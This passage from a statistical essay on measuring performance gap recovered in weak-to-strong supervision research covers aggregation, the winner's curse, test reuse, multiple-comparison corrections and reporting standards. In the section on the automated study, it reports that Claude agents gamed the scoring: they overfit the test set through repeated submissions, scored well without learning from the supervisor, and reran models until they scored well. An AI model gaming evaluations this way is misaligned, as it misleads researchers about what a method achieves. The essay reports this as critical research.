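| CRC (largely unsupervised) | −8.43 | −19.47 | −2.05 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

If methods were ranked by their plain mean PGR, difference in means would come first by a wide margin because of a PGR of 5.38 on a dataset with no visible performance gap. The paper's best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, would score 0.27 instead of 0.75. Contrast pairs are pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the question is answered true or false.

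In an appendix, Mallen and colleagues call PGR values "noisy and heavy tailed" and say they always average AUROCs across models and datasets before taking the differences and the ratio. They add that they care more about the PGR of the whole population than about the average of many separate PGRs.

The rule makes the denominator a gap of 34 points, which sampling error barely changes. It also counts real failures according to their size in points. The CCS probe's ratio of −6.68 on capitals is at least partly a real failure, because with a gap of about 4 points it implies an AUROC roughly 27 points below the floor. Averaging the scores counts this as a 27-point loss on one of 11 datasets, which seems about right.

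The drawback is that datasets with wide gaps dominate. The gap was 56 points for squaring numbers and 12 points for modular addition, so squaring counts nearly five times as much. Its gap is wide because Bob's errors there happen to be very different from the truth, which put the floor at 0.26, far worse than guessing. That doesn't make squaring five times as important for overseeing AI, yet a method that worked only on arithmetic could look good overall.

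Correcting for lucky guesses leaves PGR unchanged on a single task, but it changes how much each task counts when researchers average scores across tasks with different question formats. The correction doubles every gap on yes-or-no tests but multiplies gaps on four-option tests by only 4/3. Researchers who mix formats therefore have to choose a scale and explain the choice.

### The median over 22 tasks

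Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across their 22 language datasets. The median of 22 sorted values is the midpoint between the 11th and 12th, so ten tasks could have absurd PGRs without making the median absurd. The median also counts every task equally, so tasks with wide performance gaps don't dominate.

Narrow gaps can still bias the median PGR a little, because the measured PGR on a task with no gap is centred near 0.5. Suppose ten of the 22 tasks have no gap and a method has no effect on the other twelve, which have 10-point gaps and 1,000 questions per arm. The median would then be around 0.06 instead of 0, a small error compared with the one the same ten tasks could cause in a mean.

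The bigger drawback is that a median can hide bad results on almost half the tasks. A method that recovers 80% of the gap on twelve tasks and makes the student worse than its supervisor on the other ten has a median PGR of 80%. For a technique meant to keep AI systems under control, those ten tasks may matter most. Burns and colleagues plot all 22 datasets and point out that the confidence loss helped little or did harm on some. But they replaced the datasets' names with numbers in a random order, so readers can't tell which tasks went badly.

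The difference between two medians also need not equal the median difference. The confidence loss raised the median PGR by about 55 points, but it may have helped a typical task by more or less than that, because the median task may not be the same one before and after. In the five-task example, the medians of A and B differ by 0.1, while A's typical lead on a task is 0.2. For the same reason, a PGR calculated from the three median accuracies need not equal the median PGR. A paper that compares two methods should give the median of the differences, or count the tasks on which each method wins.

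### Atari scores and the interquartile mean

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have dealt with the same kind of fraction for years. They often test on dozens of Atari video games whose points mean different things, so they rescale each score:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{average human} - \text{random play}}$$

A human-normalised game score is PGR with random play as the weak arm and a human as the ceiling. In a mean of such scores, one game can outweigh all the others. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. On the game James Bond, two of the algorithms they compared had normalised scores above 50, or more than fifty times the human's margin over random play.

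Many papers therefore reported medians, usually over three to five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and repeatedly drew small samples of runs to see what a typical paper would have found. The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison would have taken 50 to 100 runs. They were also biased. One algorithm's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, while its average advantage over a rival was only 0.08.

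They recommend the interquartile mean instead, calculated from the pooled scores of every run on every game. It resists outliers nearly as well as a median, but needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement because it averages the middle half of the scores rather than using only one or two.

They compute the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game. In their tests, the percentile interval worked well with ten runs per game but was too narrow with three. Outside games, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses both tools to compare methods for allocating radio capacity.

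The method needs some changes for PGR. The Atari formula treats the random and human scores as fixed, so only the agent's score varies between runs, but in a weak-to-strong experiment the reference scores are noisy too. All students on a task share the same reference scores, so running more students doesn't reduce the error in those scores. The bootstrap should therefore redraw supervisors, ceiling runs and test questions along with the students. Trimming removes only a quarter of the values at each end, so if more than a quarter of the tasks have narrow gaps and happen to err in the same direction, some of their values will remain.

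Two other suggestions from Agarwal and colleagues also suit performance gap recovered. Papers on Procgen, another set of games, had divided scores by those of a standard algorithm called PPO. This division produced heavy tails, and Agarwal and colleagues advise normalizing with each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead, which resembles the fixed ceiling that Chen and colleagues used for safety benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues also report the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. For supervision methods that share a supervisor and ceiling, this probability can be computed from the student scores alone.

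### Dropping tasks with small gaps

An alternative is to leave out the troublesome tasks. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a blog post from a non-profit research group, dropped four of 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999. That choice is hard to object to, since those datasets left almost no gap for any method to recover.

Requiring a minimum measured gap is more dangerous. Suppose a task has a true gap of 3 points, with a supervisor accuracy of 0.70 and 1,000 questions per arm, and the researchers keep only tasks with a measured gap of at least 5 points. This task passes about one time in six, and when it does, its measured gap averages 6.1 points, about twice the true gap.

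An overestimated denominator should make PGR too low, and if the error is all in the ceiling, it does. With a precisely known weak score, the tasks that pass would on average show 54% of their true PGR. But part of the error usually comes from the weak score, which also affects the student's gain. For independent arms, the average measured PGR at a given measured gap Ĝ is

$$\beta + (R-\beta)\,\frac{G}{\hat G}$$

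Here β is the centre of the ratio's Cauchy part. It equals 0.5 when the weak and ceiling scores are equally noisy, so the filter then pulls PGR towards 0.5. In this example, a student that matches the ceiling (true PGR of 1) would average 0.76 after the filter, one with a true PGR of 0.8 would average 0.66, and a useless method (true PGR of 0) would average 0.26. The filter hardly affects PGRs on tasks with a true gap of 10 points, because those tasks almost always pass it.

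Economists often apply the same filter to their own ratios, discarding an analysis if the denominator isn't clearly different from zero. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, show that this makes the bias worse. They also prove that if the denominator must be positive in theory, keeping only the analyses where its estimate is positive roughly halves the median bias and leaves the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals almost unchanged. No other cut-off reduces the median bias as much.

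This result gives some support to the practice in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which treats PGR as invalid where the weak model outscores the ceiling and leaves those table cells blank. However, the result concerns the bias of a single ratio. The remaining gaps are positive but can still be tiny, so a mean of their PGRs would be as fragile as before.

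Researchers who want a stricter filter can reduce the harm in several ways:

- They can fix the threshold before seeing the scores. This prevents them from choosing a cut-off that favours their method, but it doesn't remove the bias just described.
- They can measure the gap for the filter on separate data, such as half of the test questions, and calculate PGR on the other half. Luck in one half then has no effect on the other. A narrow task that slips through still has an erratic PGR, so it is best to combine the surviving tasks by averaging scores.
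- They can report the overall result with and without the filter. If the two disagree, the narrow tasks are driving the conclusion.

Choosing models for their gap before the main experiment is similar to using separate data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their weak and strong models partly because the gap between them was substantial. They also reported PGR separately for chat, mathematics and coding, which was useful when they applied two methods developed on the chat data to the other tasks. One method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

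Any filter also changes the question. After it, the result describes only tasks on which the supervisor is well below the ceiling.

### These tasks, or tasks in general?

A summary over tasks can describe the tasks in the experiment or a wider population from which they came, and the interval depends on which. For method A in the five-task example, the PGR of the averaged scores is 0.58. If only those five tasks matter, the sole error is in measuring them, and the Fieller interval is 0.47 to 0.68. If the claim is about similar tasks in general, the interval must also reflect how much the tasks differ. For n tasks, an approximate standard error is

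$$\frac{1}{\sum_i G_i}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_i (D_i - \hat R\,G_i)^2}$$

where Dᵢ is the student's gain on task i. This adds up how far each task's gain is from what the overall PGR would predict. With the t multiplier for five tasks, the interval becomes 0.35 to 0.80, about twice as wide.

The stratified bootstrap of Agarwal and colleagues keeps every game in every resample, so its intervals apply only to those games. To cover tasks in general, a researcher would also resample whole tasks. The hierarchical model already describes the wider population, and τ helps predict the result on a new task. For method A, the PGR on a new task could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0, although the average is known much more precisely.

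These wider intervals assume that the tasks resemble a random sample of the ones that matter. Popular language datasets are not a random sample of the problems on which people will need to supervise stronger systems, so EleutherAI words its conclusion carefully. A confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of 21 datasets, but two tests across datasets gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which the researchers describe as weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset similar to theirs. A test that only counts the 16 wins would give 0.013. The difference suggests that the few defeats tended to be larger than the wins, so a method that is better on a typical task may not be better on average.

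Model pairs are even harder to treat as a sample, because they share models. Eight model sizes make 28 pairs of a smaller supervisor and a larger student, but these involve only seven supervisors and seven ceilings. One unlucky ceiling run affects every pair with that student. In one chart, Burns and colleagues show the median PGR over all pairs and language datasets, with error bars showing the standard error of the mean. These error bars don't measure the uncertainty of the median, and they are probably also too small if they treat the pairs as independent. A bootstrap should resample each model's training runs and recompute PGR for every pair that uses the model.

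An average over pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers included. In the 2023 chess experiments, for example, adding a few closely matched pairs would have raised the average without any change in the method. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning (2024)* reports PGR for several weak models but finds no meaningful insight in how it varies between them. Where PGR follows a clear trend, as in chess, a curve of PGR against supervisor size is more informative than an average.

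## How much does trying many methods inflate the best result?

If researchers score 20 equally good methods and report the best one, its measured score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high. In the wide-gap example (scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on 1,000 questions per arm), that is 2.6 points of accuracy, or 0.26 of PGR. If all 20 methods truly recover half of the gap, the best one would therefore seem to recover about three-quarters of it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even if every measurement is unbiased, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

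### The best of twenty

Suppose K methods have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The largest error is below a given value only if all K errors are. Measured in units of σ, the probability that this happens at x is Φ(x) to the power K, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal curve. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

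$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the normal curve. The best score is too high by κσ on average. In the table, the PGR columns divide this by the true gap, because errors in the weak and ceiling scores are the same for every method and can't change which one wins.

| Methods tried | κ | Accuracy, wide gap | PGR, wide gap | PGR, narrow gap |
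|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 points | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.4 points | 0.34 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.4 points | 0.44 | 2.33 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of methods, so going from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it. A small gap increases it far more, making the inflation in PGR about five times larger in the narrow-gap example.

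Choosing the best of many methods also makes false positives more likely in significance tests. A single useless method has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat its supervisor by 1.96 standard errors or more. With 20 useless methods compared against the same supervisor score, the chance that at least one does so is about 21%.

The problem is worse if researchers also choose which task or model pair to report, because random error in the denominator then also affects which result is highest. With 20 tasks like the narrow-gap example, the chance that at least one PGR exceeds its true value by more than 10 is over one in four.

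### Shared questions and real differences

Methods usually take the same test, which reduces the inflation because shared luck cancels, as in any paired comparison. Suppose any two of the students have the same true accuracy, and one is right and the other wrong on a fraction d of the n questions. The inflation is then

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two students with 75% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree in this way on 37.5% of the questions, which gives the inflation of 2.6 points found above for the best of 20. If they disagree on only 10%, the inflation falls to 1.3 points, or 0.13 of PGR. But methods don't share luck in training, so if each has one training run and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the inflation rises again to 2.3 points.

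Real differences between the methods also matter. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding. If the true accuracies have standard deviation s and each method's own error has standard error e, then the winner's average lead over the typical method is

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{of which the fraction } \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} \text{ is real}$$

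With 20 methods and s and e both equal to one point, the winner is expected to score 2.6 points above the mean of all the methods, and half of that lead is real. Picking the top scorer therefore finds better methods on average but exaggerates how much better they are.

Researchers can use the same fraction to shrink the winner's lead to a more realistic size. Hu and Tang tried this on language models that rewrote their own instructions and scored the rewrites on 16 questions. The winners' average advantage was 5.0 points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the correct figure afterwards. Estimates of the fraction from single experiments were imprecise, so shrinking works better on average than for any one winner.

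### Choosing when to stop training

A training run produces a series of slightly different models, so reporting the one with the highest test accuracy is another way of choosing the best of many. Burns and colleagues gained 15 percentage points of PGR on the language datasets by stopping each student when its test accuracy peaked, and part of that gain may be luck. The same rule added about 5 points in reward modelling.

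Much of this increase is probably real, because stopping early limits how far students copy their supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often began to fall well before the student had seen all the data once. For wide gaps, choosing when to stop by the correct answers rather than the weak labels added 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which discourages imitation. If the increase were pure luck, changing the loss should have made little difference.

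Luck still contributes, and Burns and colleagues note that noisy evaluations may slightly overstate the best accuracies. Suppose ten checkpoints in the wide-gap example have equal true accuracy, and any two disagree on 5% of the questions. Picking the one with the highest measured accuracy would add 0.08 to PGR through luck alone. Researchers could separate luck from the real gain by choosing the stopping point on half of the test questions and measuring accuracy on the other half.

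Burns and colleagues also checked students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language datasets throughout the project. According to their appendix, they tuned the methods' settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. They therefore measured the rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% on a student they had not used for tuning.

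The safeguard is incomplete because the median includes the eight datasets used for tuning. Students of different sizes answered the same test questions, so some luck could have carried over from the smaller models to GPT-4. Readers can check for this because the tuned datasets are numbers 5 to 12 in the chart of all 22. Burns and colleagues also list ten other kinds of method they tried, most of which gave little or no improvement in early experiments. That list helps readers judge how many methods the successful ones were selected from.

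### Nine agents and one test set

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest published search for a high PGR. In their automated study, nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise PGR on a dataset of chat responses, where a model predicts which of two responses people prefer. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

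Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with tools for training models, and could read the other agents' findings and code. The agents chose their own experiments, starting from different and deliberately vague research directions. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, although Anthropic reports that their PGR was still almost three times the human figure.

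Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use for tuning. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also found ways to score well on some tasks without learning from the weak supervisor, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

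Luck could account for part of the 0.97. As a rough guide, suppose the test had 2,000 questions and the gap was 15 points. If 1,000 equally good students made independent errors, luck would inflate the best one's PGR by about 0.21. That is a serious error, but it would leave most of the improvement over 0.23 unexplained.

Repeated selection can inflate a score more than a single choice does, because luck from many submissions can add up. If 1,000 sets of random answers were scored on a yes-or-no test with 1,000 questions, the best set would get about 55%. A majority vote among all the sets that scored above 50% would get about 71% on the same test, but would still be no better than guessing on new questions. An agent that builds each model from the earlier ones that scored best could accumulate luck in a similar way.

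The best evidence that the agents found real improvements comes from the two methods that Wen and colleagues carried over from chat to mathematics and coding, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

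Luck on the chat questions can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. The retuning may have somewhat inflated these figures too, and two methods on two datasets are a small sample. Still, the first method clearly works on more than the data the agents searched on. The second seems to depend on the dataset. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on coding.

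The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production.

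The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* stresses that the improvement vanished in production, and treats the agents' attempts to game the scoring as another warning sign. Anthropic's explanation is that the production test was a limited early trial of one idea with a simple scoring method, though it accepts that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. In the newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark repeats that caveat but sees the study as an early sign that AI research can be automated.

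*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that AI agents are likely to produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains undetected systematic errors. Chen and colleagues consider work on measurable problems comparatively safe, because a benchmark rather than a fallible person decides whether a method works. This reasonably addresses the risk of poor human judgement, but the chosen method's score will still be inflated if agents can use the benchmark to choose among hundreds of attempts.

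### How much does reusing a test matter in practice?

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of repeated scoring directly and got quite different results. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model writes four new versions of its instructions, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current version. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

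The loops could show gains even when held-out accuracy didn't improve. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that already worked well, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found far less inflation. Their Claude agents developed models for eight tasks, including reward modelling, and received only a score for each attempt. After up to several hundred attempts, scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on held-out data.

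Bertran and colleagues argue that successful training methods can usually be described in a few words, and so contain little information about the test questions. To check this, they summarised the agents' methods in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summaries to new agents that couldn't see the test. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agents roughly matched or exceeded the original performance.

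Differences in test set size probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of Bertran and colleagues' test sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, whereas Hu and Tang's had 16 to 256. The agents' instructions may matter as well. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

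Even mild inflation can matter for PGR. In a version of the experiment that told agents only whether each attempt beat their previous best, accuracy on the five classification tasks differed by up to 1.9 points between reused and held-out data. That is small when comparing accuracies, but it would change PGR by 0.19 if the gap were 10 points.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If a researcher trains the same method with ten seeds and keeps the model with the highest score, that model may be better than the others, or it may only suit the test questions. Testing all ten models on a second set of questions can help distinguish these explanations. If the models really differ in quality, the seeds that did well on the first test should also do well on the second.

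*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much a safety property of image classifiers varies with the training seed. Le and Cao counted the images for which a program could prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the model's answer. They trained ten models on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars, changing only the seed within each set, and compared the results on two groups of 50 images.

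For the digits, the correlation between the two groups was at least 0.97, so seeds that did well in one group also tended to do well in the other. For the Mars photographs, it fell as low as 0.31, depending on how large a change to the pixels the researchers allowed. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Sampling error would produce roughly this contrast. A result based on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is near one half. The digit models differed by far more than that, with standard deviations of 20 to 29 points between seeds. At the setting with the lowest correlation, the Mars models had a standard deviation of only 6 points, so chance differences in which images were used could easily change their order.

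Ordinary accuracy may be closer to the Mars case, or worse. Le and Cao cite an experiment by Jordan (2023) in which seeds' scores on two test sets had a correlation of 0.03, so seeds that scored well on one set were no better on the other. Weak-to-strong students may vary more than the models in that experiment, but a researcher would need a second test to show this.

Even if a seed keeps scoring well, it provides evidence only about one model, not about the training method. AI agents also sometimes rerun a model until it scores well, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught.

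### Correcting for a fixed list of methods

Researchers who know in advance which methods they will compare can require stronger evidence to account for the number of comparisons, though the right correction depends on the claim.

| Correction | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Holm | Multiply the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and stop at the first that isn't significant | A few claims, all of which should be reliable |
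| Benjamini–Hochberg | Choose an acceptable share of false findings, q. Find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most q × i/m, and accept every result up to that rank | Screening many methods for further study |
| Dunnett | Use a cut-off that allows for the errors the comparisons share through a common baseline | Several new methods against one baseline |
| Max-statistic bootstrap | Resample questions and training runs, record the largest standardised error among the methods each time, and take a high percentile of these as the cut-off | Many similar methods on the same test |

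Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim, no matter how the results are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of accepted findings that are false. It suits a search for promising ideas but not the headline claim of a paper.

Comparing 20 methods with one baseline raises the cut-off for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.9 with Dunnett's method and about 3.0 for the best result with Holm's. The bootstrap cut-off ranges from 1.96, if the methods are practically identical, to about 3.0, if their errors are unrelated. If a student's lead over the baseline has a standard error of one point, the best of 20 students would need to lead by about 3 points instead of 2.

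Hu and Tang tested in four settings whether a larger set of questions reduced the inflation, and used Holm's method to correct the p-values. The corrected values were 0.002, 0.037, 0.037 and 0.058, so the reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings.

These corrections help establish that a method beats the baseline, but they don't lower the best-scoring method's PGR, so the estimate of how much of the gap it recovers stays inflated. They also require a complete list of the methods tried, including the failures. A researcher or agent that designs each new method after seeing the last score has no list fixed in advance.

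### Testing the winner again

The simplest way to get an unbiased figure is to retrain the winning method with new seeds and score it on new questions. In the example with 20 methods, 10% disagreement and one point of variation between seeds, the winner's accuracy was 2.3 points too high. New seeds would remove about 1.5 points of that. The other 0.8 points come from luck with the questions, which only new questions can remove. The supervisor and ceiling should answer the new questions too, in case they are harder than the old ones.

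If there are only 1,000 questions, researchers can choose the best method on 500 and report its score on the rest. In the wide-gap example, this would raise the standard error of PGR from 0.17 to 0.24. The larger error is worth accepting if the split removes a bias of 0.26, but less so when choosing between two very similar methods.

Even a small second test can expose a large error. Hu and Tang took loops that used 16 questions to select instructions, and scored the first and last instructions from each loop on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. PGR would need a much larger second test, because an error of 5.7 points is more than half of a 10-point gap.

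Keeping the final test separate is especially important in automated research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems favoured candidates with high test scores even when other candidates had better training and validation results. *AIRA_2* (2026) avoids this by using separate data for the search, the choice of a final method and the reported result. The agents see scores only from the search data.

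Testing a method on new questions from the same dataset doesn't show whether it depends on that dataset's peculiarities, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. A new dataset is most useful when researchers claim that a method works generally, and they should not use it until they have finalized the method and its settings.

### Limiting what a test reveals

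If collecting new questions after every attempt is impractical, researchers can reuse the same test for months but limit how much information each score gives about it. Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015, called the reusable holdout. It compares performance on the training data and the held-out data, and returns the training score if the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

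In the same year, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder for machine learning competitions. It gives a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the best so far. Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version that reports only whether the submission was an improvement. Their agents did at least as well with this yes-or-no feedback as with full scores on all eight tasks, so the restriction seems to do little harm in practice.

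The stricter version also guarantees a margin of error for the final score. An agent sees only yes-or-no answers from the test, so only a limited number of final models are possible, and a statistical correction can cover all of them at once. With 5,000 questions, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the final score is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. A more precise calculation can roughly halve that margin for highly accurate models.

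For PGR, this guarantee is often too weak to be useful on its own. When the gap is 10 points, a margin of 4.7 points is a PGR margin of 0.47, and reducing the margin to one point with the basic formula would take about 110,000 questions. Limited feedback is a good way to run a long search, but researchers should still measure the winning method on new data.

### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, methods and analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from trying several tasks, stopping rules or scales and reporting whichever combination looks best. It works better for a final experiment with a few clear claims than for an early search meant to find ideas that nobody could have listed beforehand.

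Hu and Tang first did exploratory runs with three seeds, in which loops with 16 questions seemed to make a model worse at classifying banking queries. They then preregistered an experiment with eight new seeds and a fresh set of 600 held-out questions. The average drop was only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the eight runs didn't get worse.

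## What should a paper report with a gap-recovered figure?

A paper that reports a PGR should also report the three scores behind it, their uncertainty, and the choices that led the researchers to that figure. Existing standards require much of this for a single accuracy score, but offer little guidance on a ratio of two noisy differences.

### What existing standards require

Many researchers who publish a PGR will have to fill in the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which rejects papers submitted without it. One question is whether the paper gives error bars or similar information, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors should state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Symmetric bars must not extend to impossible values,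 such as a negative error rate. Other questions cover how the authors chose their training settings and whether failed experiments used extra compute. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, and the checklist's example is that error bars would take too much compute.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist of 32 items in eight modules, one of which covers metrics and uncertainty. It is meant for research that uses machine learning as a scientific tool, so it applies to oversight experiments only by extension.

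*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what AI developers should publish about tests of their models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, goes further than NeurIPS in some ways. A report must at least give a measure of uncertainty and its confidence level. For full credit, it must also give the number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty for any human baseline. The baseline requirement matters for PGR because the weak and ceiling scores are measurements too. Developers should also state which results would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance. But the runs in STREAM are repeated tests of one model, so ten tests of the same student would satisfy the standard without showing how much a newly trained student might differ.

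NIST, the US standards agency, published more guidance in 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers variation from sampling a model's answers and from the choice of test items, and suggests publishing item-level results alongside the totals. A second publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report* explains that the estimate of general accuracy has a wider interval, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general.

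The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) calls for uncertainty estimates, separate data for tuning and final results, a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded, and a documented method of aggregation. It also describes preregistration as best practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, along with the equation or code for each measure. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

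The NeurIPS checklist, the Network's document, the Canadian post and STREAM's criteria for reporting model performance have no rule for normalised ratios, so a paper can follow them all and still mislead. For example, Cui and colleagues published a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. This could satisfy the NeurIPS question on error bars, because a standard deviation over three seeds is an acceptable answer, but that standard deviation is calculated as if the gap were known exactly.

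A rule about dividing by uncertain differences would fit in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which the agency invited comments in November 2026. The draft covers uplift, the usual term for how much access to AI improves people's performance. Like performance gap recovered, uplift is measured against a baseline.

### What to report with a PGR

1. The weak, student and ceiling scores, with standard errors. Readers can calculate the ratio from the scores but can't work back from the ratio to the scores. A paper should also give the standard errors of the three differences, S − W, C − W and C − S. Models that share test questions have correlated errors, and these figures supply the covariance that Fieller's method needs:

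   $$\text{cov}(S-W,\;C-W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{var}(S-W) + \text{var}(C-W) - \text{var}(C-S)\big]$$

2. The gap and its z-score. If the z-score is below 1.96, the Fieller interval is unbounded and a single PGR means little.

3. The interval method and the variation it covers. Different methods give very different intervals when the gap is small. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a good example of such a statement. It explains that its intervals cover variation across test items, but not errors in the judge's labels or variation between training seeds. For one set of results, the researchers used 10,000 bootstrap resamples because the limits changed from one random seed to another with only 2,000. An interval without a method is hard to trust. Miller found that the simple intervals in the technical report on Llama 3 were probably too narrow in some cases and too wide in others.

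4. The number of training runs in each arm, and which students learned from which supervisor. Ten students of one supervisor share its luck. Repeated tests of one trained model belong in a separate count.

5. How the researchers trained and tuned the ceiling model. A badly tuned ceiling inflates every positive PGR, and no confidence interval reveals it. The paper should give the training data, the settings tried and the stopping rule for both the ceiling and the student. The same problem arises in tests of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators need to know the most a model can do. AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's institute, stresses that finding this upper limit is far from straightforward.

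6. The strong model's score with prompting alone. PGR starts from the supervisor's score, so it can be positive even if training made the strong model worse.

7. The aggregation rule and any minimum gap, both fixed in advance. A mean PGR and the PGR of averaged scores can rank the same methods differently. Even a single task may need a rule. When Cui and colleagues trained one student with several supervisors, there was no single weak score, so they averaged the PGRs measured against each supervisor. For a minimum gap, there is a precedent in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of image models that divides by the improvement from fine-tuning. It required fine-tuning to raise accuracy by at least 20 points, and replaced one dataset because the untrained model's reported accuracy left too little room for that. It also gives raw costs beside the normalised figures.

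8. The number of methods, stopping rules and scoring scales tried, including the failures. The best of many scores is partly luck, and readers can't judge how much without knowing how many there were. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that evaluators could choose whichever scoring method makes their results look best.

9. The chosen method's result on held-out data, because luck in the selection inflates its score on the data used to choose it. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more. Those proportions would often leave too few questions for a PGR. In the example with a 10-point gap and 1,000 questions per arm, keeping only 200 for the final test would cut the gap z-score from 5.2 to 2.3.

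### A model table and paragraph

The table shows how an invented study could report one method on two tasks. Scores are percentages, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | Weak | Strong model, prompted | Student | Ceiling | Gain, S − W | Gap, C − W | Gap z-score | PGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
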